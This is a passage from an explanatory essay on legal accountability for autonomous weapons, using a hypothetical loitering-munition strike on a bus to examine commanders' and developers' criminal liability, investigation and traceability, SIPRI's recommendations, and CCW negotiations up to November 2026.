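Whether a commander who knew the 87 per cent figure foresaw a risk or a near-certainty depends on the legal system. Many civil law systems count a result as intended if the accused foresaw it as certain or highly probable, and 87 per cent could well qualify. Common law systems tend to require practical or virtual certainty, and a 13 per cent chance that no civilian vehicle is hit probably leaves too much doubt. The Rome Statute's "will occur" also suggests a stricter test. On the same assumptions, the munition would have to encounter 90 civilian vehicles before the chance reached 99 per cent. The difference matters less under the protocol, because a commander who launches knowing the 87 per cent figure is at least reckless.

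A loitering munition destroys itself in its first strike, so the 87 per cent figure is also the chance that it never reaches an armoured vehicle. A commander who launches it anyway expects it to hit civilian traffic rather than an armoured vehicle. Prosecutors could argue that nobody would choose such an attack for its military value, and that the commander was at best indifferent to what it hit.

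With two civilian vehicles, the commander foresees only a risk. Under the protocol, the outcome would depend on whether taking that risk was unjustified, given the importance of the target and whether the commander could have waited or watched the road. The ICC would probably acquit unless it recognized *dolus eventualis* and found that the commander had accepted the death of civilians. But if the commander launches twenty such munitions and each meets two civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is again 87 per cent. Criminal trials usually concern particular attacks, so each launch might look defensible by itself, though later launches would be harder to defend once a munition has hit a bus. Gaeta suggests that someone who attacks with a system that has already struck unintended targets could be acting with intent.

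The assumption that errors are independent is unrealistic for software, because a program that mistakes one model of bus for an armoured vehicle will probably do so every time under similar conditions. If all 40 vehicles were so alike that the software got either all of them right or all of them wrong, the chance of a wrongful strike would be 5 per cent instead of 87 per cent. The error rate is also uncertain. Bo notes that an accuracy rate measured on one sample may not hold in new circumstances.

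Few commanders would have figures like these, and experts disagree about what users must know. Some say users need to understand how the weapon works, while the experts SIPRI consulted thought they only need to know its effects in the particular attack. Every user has to rely to some extent on the work of designers and testers. The traffic may be easier to foresee than the software's errors. In a March 2026 position paper, the ICRC wrote that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, but that these constraints are loosening. Sending a munition to search a busy road would clearly depart from that practice.

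### Can commanders answer for a machine's "crimes"?

Commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes they fail to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control if the commander knew or "should have known" about them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, repress them or submit them for investigation. The ICTY's statute used the phrase "had reason to know", and the tribunal looked for information that had put the commander on notice. Some lawyers hope this doctrine will close the gap left by the strict rules on intent, because a negligent failure to find out about crimes can be enough for liability.

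Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a weapon cannot commit a crime because it has no guilty state of mind. Some scholars nevertheless compare an autonomous weapon to a human subordinate, which would make its commander responsible for its "crimes". Punishing the weapon would also be pointless. The GGE's guiding principles warn against treating these weapons as if they were human, and Alessandra Spadaro makes the objection in the title of an article that Bo cites, "A Weapon is No Subordinate". In *Introduction*, which opens the journal issue containing Spadaro's article, Gaeta and Bo say that the focus should be on regulating how people develop and use the technology.

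Command responsibility is therefore less useful for prosecuting the bus strike than its low standard of knowledge suggests. It doesn't apply if the commander launched the munition personally, because no subordinate was involved. Nor does it apply if a lieutenant launched the munition because of an honest mistake, since the lieutenant then committed no crime that the commander could have failed to prevent. It would apply if the lieutenant knew that the munition would hit buses and the commander had ignored reports of similar earlier strikes.

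Bo and colleagues describe a proposal by Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias that a commander has effective control over an AWS if they can monitor it in real time, change its instructions and abort its operations. Buchan and Tsagourias also argue that commanders must keep up with the technology, and that one who knows of a software update that would make the weapon more accurate but does not install it could be negligent. This is a sensible account of what a careful commander should do, but a court would still need to find that a human subordinate had committed a crime.

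### Could the developers be guilty?

Engineers decide much of what the munition will recognise as an armoured vehicle. An engineer who deliberately made it attack buses would have the necessary intent. A more likely defendant is one who knew the software performed badly on large civilian vehicles and delivered it anyway.

Bo and colleagues think the most suitable charge for an engineer is aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a crime, because the help can come long before the crime and far from it. But if the commander made an innocent mistake, there was no crime for the engineer to assist. The engineer's contribution must also have had a substantial effect on the crime, which is hard to show when designers, programmers and data labellers worked on the system at different times, perhaps for different companies, and the commander later adjusted its settings.

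A war crime must also be linked to an armed conflict, and developers usually work in peacetime. Gaeta concludes that, in principle, a programmer cannot be responsible for a war crime that results from a system failure. She contrasts this with Bo's view that programmers keep significant control over a weapon through the choices they build into it, and could be responsible if they could foresee the risk of a crime. Bo's argument is strongest for an engineer who updates the software during a war, because the link to the conflict is then much easier to establish.

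The mental element is also an obstacle to conviction. In general, a person who assists a war crime must know about the conflict and that their conduct will assist the crime. The Rome Statute also requires that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Commentators disagree about what this adds, but an engineer who wanted the munition to hit tanks and tolerated its errors would seem to lack that purpose. A court that required only knowledge might come closer to convicting, although an engineer who knows that software has a flaw does not necessarily know that someone will use it to commit a crime.

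Gaeta suggests that lawyers could also read the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I as binding the individuals who develop or acquire them, as well as the state. A serious violation might then make those individuals criminally responsible, though she says this idea still needs to be explored. It could apply to an official who approved the munition without any review. But states normally review weapons before a war begins, so prosecutors would still have to link the official's failure to an armed conflict.

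## Can violations be traced, and what have states done with the report's proposals?

Before a court can judge the commander who launched the munition, or an engineer who knew about flaws in its software, someone must find out why it hit a bus. The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I require states to investigate. States must search for people suspected of grave breaches, whatever their nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another party. They must also suppress lesser violations, for example through disciplinary measures. But the treaties do not specify how to investigate. Bo and colleagues note wide agreement that investigations should be independent, impartial, prompt and effective, but each state decides what evidence to collect and how much is enough. States rarely publish details of their procedures.

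Most investigations are internal. Some armed forces routinely assess the results of every strike. Safety investigations look for technical causes after a mishap. Administrative investigations cover a wider range of incidents, including systemic failures and violations that are not crimes, and can lead to a criminal investigation if they find evidence of a war crime. Outsiders can also investigate, including prosecutors in other states, the International Criminal Court and UN commissions of inquiry.

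Bo and colleagues expect administrative and safety investigations to matter more for autonomous weapons, because the harm may come from several small failures rather than one person's crime. In the bus case, neither the missing software tests nor the intelligence officer's failure to mention the traffic is a war crime. A criminal investigator might therefore end the inquiry, but an administrative investigator could still report both failures.

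Internal investigations already have a poor reputation. They often reach different conclusions from journalists and civil society groups. Critics blame missing recordings, a preference for military sources over civilian ones, and the treatment of each strike as an isolated event. Treating strikes separately would be especially harmful with software, which can repeat the same mistake in every munition that runs it.

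### Black boxes and flight recorders

Machine learning makes evidence harder to gather. Engineers train a recognition system on examples instead of writing its rules. They can observe its inputs and outputs, but not necessarily how it got from one to the other. Investigators might therefore never learn why the munition classified the bus as an armoured vehicle.

However, a computerised weapon can record a great deal. In 2018 the United Kingdom told the GGE that there should be "an auditable trail of the decision makers" behind any weapon it fields, and that automated recording might improve accountability. The United States argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons could make it easier to investigate and report possible violations. Bo and colleagues compare such logs to the flight recorders some have proposed for self-driving cars. They also suggest that states use the legal review of a weapon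 to assess how opaque it is.

How much a network's opacity hinders an investigation depends on what the investigators need to know. If test records show that the software often mistook buses for armoured vehicles, and a log shows that the commander received those results, a court could judge the commander without knowing what happened inside the network. Opacity is a bigger problem when the error is new, because it is hard to decide whether better testing would have revealed the error if nobody can say what triggered it.

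If a loitering munition is out of contact when it strikes, any recording of its last minutes is probably destroyed with it. The surviving records are those made before launch, such as the target profile, the search area, the test results and the intelligence about the road. For this kind of weapon, a log of human decisions may be more useful than an onboard recorder.

Experts also disagree about whether such records would reveal intent. Some think complex code makes it harder to connect the harm to anything a person intended. Some state representatives at SIPRI's workshop argued that the connection is easier to establish because an autonomous weapon carries out its user's intent. Their argument is reasonable for deliberate attacks, since a target profile written to match buses would be strong evidence of intent. But a profile for armoured vehicles would show only what the commander wanted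 to hit, not whether the commander foresaw a risk to buses and accepted it.

Even a perfect log helps only investigators who can see it, and outside investigators usually depend on the state to hand over evidence unless they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. Bo and colleagues call it a "sensitive question" whether internal and external investigators would get equal access. Dependence on the state seriously limits the British and American argument, because the state that launched the weapon would normally also hold the log.

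### The three recommendations

Bo and colleagues conclude that a weapon that prevents a state from tracing conduct would probably conflict with that state's duty to repress and suppress violations, and that states should not deploy it. They make three recommendations to governments.

1. States should work out what IHL requires of each person involved with an AWS, and who must do what, when and where. This includes what each of them should be able to foresee about the weapon.
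2. States should share information about how they review weapons, advise and train their forces, and investigate incidents. These exchanges could lead to written guidance and to "decision logs" that record who decided what.
3. States should agree on limits and requirements. The limits would identify technical features that make a weapon indiscriminate or its use untraceable. The requirements would set standards of intent, knowledge, behaviour and care for everyone from developers to operators.

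The third recommendation fits the two-track approach that a number of states already supported in Geneva, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Bo and colleagues also want states to define "responsible reliance", meaning the conditions under which a commander may trust the work of people earlier in the chain. That would help in the bus case, because no commander can personally retest the software before launching.

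Information-sharing looks like the easiest of the three proposals because it needs no new law. But publishing its procedures gives a government's critics a standard to hold it to, and describing how its weapons fail helps its enemies. Bo and colleagues argue that sharing would let states demonstrate compliance and learn from one another, but those benefits are a weaker incentive for a state that expects to be investigated.

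SIPRI continued the work itself with a workshop in November 2022 and a further report in March 2023. The new report, by Bruun, Bo and Netta Goussac, covers what IHL permits, prohibits and requires when states develop and use these weapons, which is largely the subject of the 2022 report's first recommendation.

The same month, Boulanin and Bo, who co-wrote the report, took the argument about evidence further in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, a post on an ICRC blog. They define traceability as the ability to trace a weapon's operation, performance and effects back to the people who developed and used it. They propose that any ban on unacceptable weapons should expressly cover designs that make this impossible, which "could include unexplainable machine learning algorithms".

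Taken literally, the proposed ban would have covered any autonomous weapon that relied on machine learning to recognise targets, because the report also says that the machine learning then used for this could not be explained. The ban also seems broader than the report's own definition requires, because test records and decision logs can sometimes connect a strike to the people behind it even if nobody can explain how the weapon recognised its target.

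### How close did the Geneva drafts come?

The GGE on LAWS finished its 2022 session in July, three months before SIPRI's report appeared, so the report could only have influenced later texts. In 2023 states gave the group a new mandate. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair drew up a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it over the next two years.

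The GGE on LAWS version of 18 December 2025 covers much of the same ground as SIPRI's proposals, but usually in less detail:

| What Bo and colleagues proposed | The draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Settle who must do what, when and where | Calls for a responsible human chain of command and a legal assessment by a human, without dividing up the tasks |
| Share national practice | Encourages voluntary exchanges about legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy |
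| Identify features that make a weapon unlawful | Prohibits weapons that are incapable of lawful use, and uses whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires, but its prohibitions name no technical features |
| Define standards of intent, knowledge and care | Says commanders and operators should understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, but does not mention intent or negligence |
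| Ensure that states can investigate | States "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents |
| Keep weapons traceable | Does not mention traceability |

The draft has a two-track structure of prohibitions and regulations. The prohibitions add little to existing law, but the regulations are more concrete. Under them, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own, and should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters. A two-hour search in an assigned area might satisfy these limits, depending on the area. States should also ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" has a mechanism such as self-destruction. The munition in the bus case might therefore comply even if nobody could call off its attack, as long as it would destroy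 itself if it found no target.

The draft uses "must" on investigations but refers only to internal mechanisms. It does not say that a state should keep logs, let outsiders see them or publish its findings.

These similarities do not show that the drafters borrowed from SIPRI, because earlier sources contain similar ideas. The draft's opening sentence on accountability closely follows the guiding principles of 2019. Bo and colleagues report that a 2021 GGE document said states must provide for investigations of reasonable suspicions, and that France, Germany and the United States called for incident-reporting procedures that year. The US Department of Defense adopted traceability as a principle for AI in 2020, and Portugal told the GGE the same year that any use of force must be retraceable to a human.

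The report could have reached the drafters through several connections. The Dutch foreign ministry helped pay for it, and SIPRI stayed involved in the talks. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a SIPRI briefing at the group's March 2026 session, organised with Canada's defence department, though it concerned a newer report on buying military AI. These connections make it plausible that some delegates knew the 2022 report, but they are not evidence that it changed the text.

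By July 2026 the draft included traceability. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph requiring that the weapons' operation and functioning be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC wanted states to keep the paragraph because it helped put the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. According to an automatically generated United Nations transcript, Mexico's delegate welcomed the new wording as a foundation for human control and accountability. The new wording was close to what Boulanin and Bo had asked for in 2023.

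The ICRC was less happy that the July draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people and no longer restricted the weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that an army uses to carry soldiers and then returns to civilian use. A weapon sent to destroy the bus may strike after it has become protected again. The restriction would prevent that kind of error, but it would not have saved the bus passengers in the hypothetical case, because the commander's intended targets, armoured vehicles, are military by nature.

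### The last week of the expert group

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after delegations had reopened parts of the text. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the chair called the result "monumental". He did not mention traceability, but said that the agreed elements included measures on responsibility and accountability, and a requirement that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect.

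Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the final report understated the group's progress, but described it as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Türkiye's delegate, however, said shortly before the report's adoption that the elements did not create new legal obligations or alter existing ones, according to another United Nations transcript.

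By then many states wanted to move on to negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 supporters. At the preparatory meeting, Austria argued that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for additional prohibitions or restrictions and wanted each state to decide the forms of human control for itself. China and the United Kingdom welcomed the report and supported further work, but neither called for a binding treaty in its statement.

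### What the November 2026 conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots put the number of states supporting binding rules at 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, *The Science Diplomat* reported that month.

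A large majority was not enough under the consensus rule. Løvold (2026) describes the final days in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, though he favours a treaty and relies partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. On Friday the text became a "framework protocol", and overnight it was weakened to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

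At around two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The deleted phrase nearly matches one in the CCW's full title, the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. It was also the closest the mandate came to the two-track approach.

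The expert group will continue drafting until 2028. States left the group to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Løvold regards this as a defeat and thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. That would free them from the Russian and American vetoes, but the resulting treaty would not bind states that did not join.

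The decision affects some of SIPRI's recommendations more than others. States can divide up responsibilities, keep decision logs and exchange information about investigations without a treaty, and a non-binding instrument could encourage them to do so. It could also describe what a careful commander should check before a launch, which would give investigators a standard for judging conduct. But it could not oblige a government to give up a weapon whose attacks cannot be traced, or to open its logs to outside investigators.
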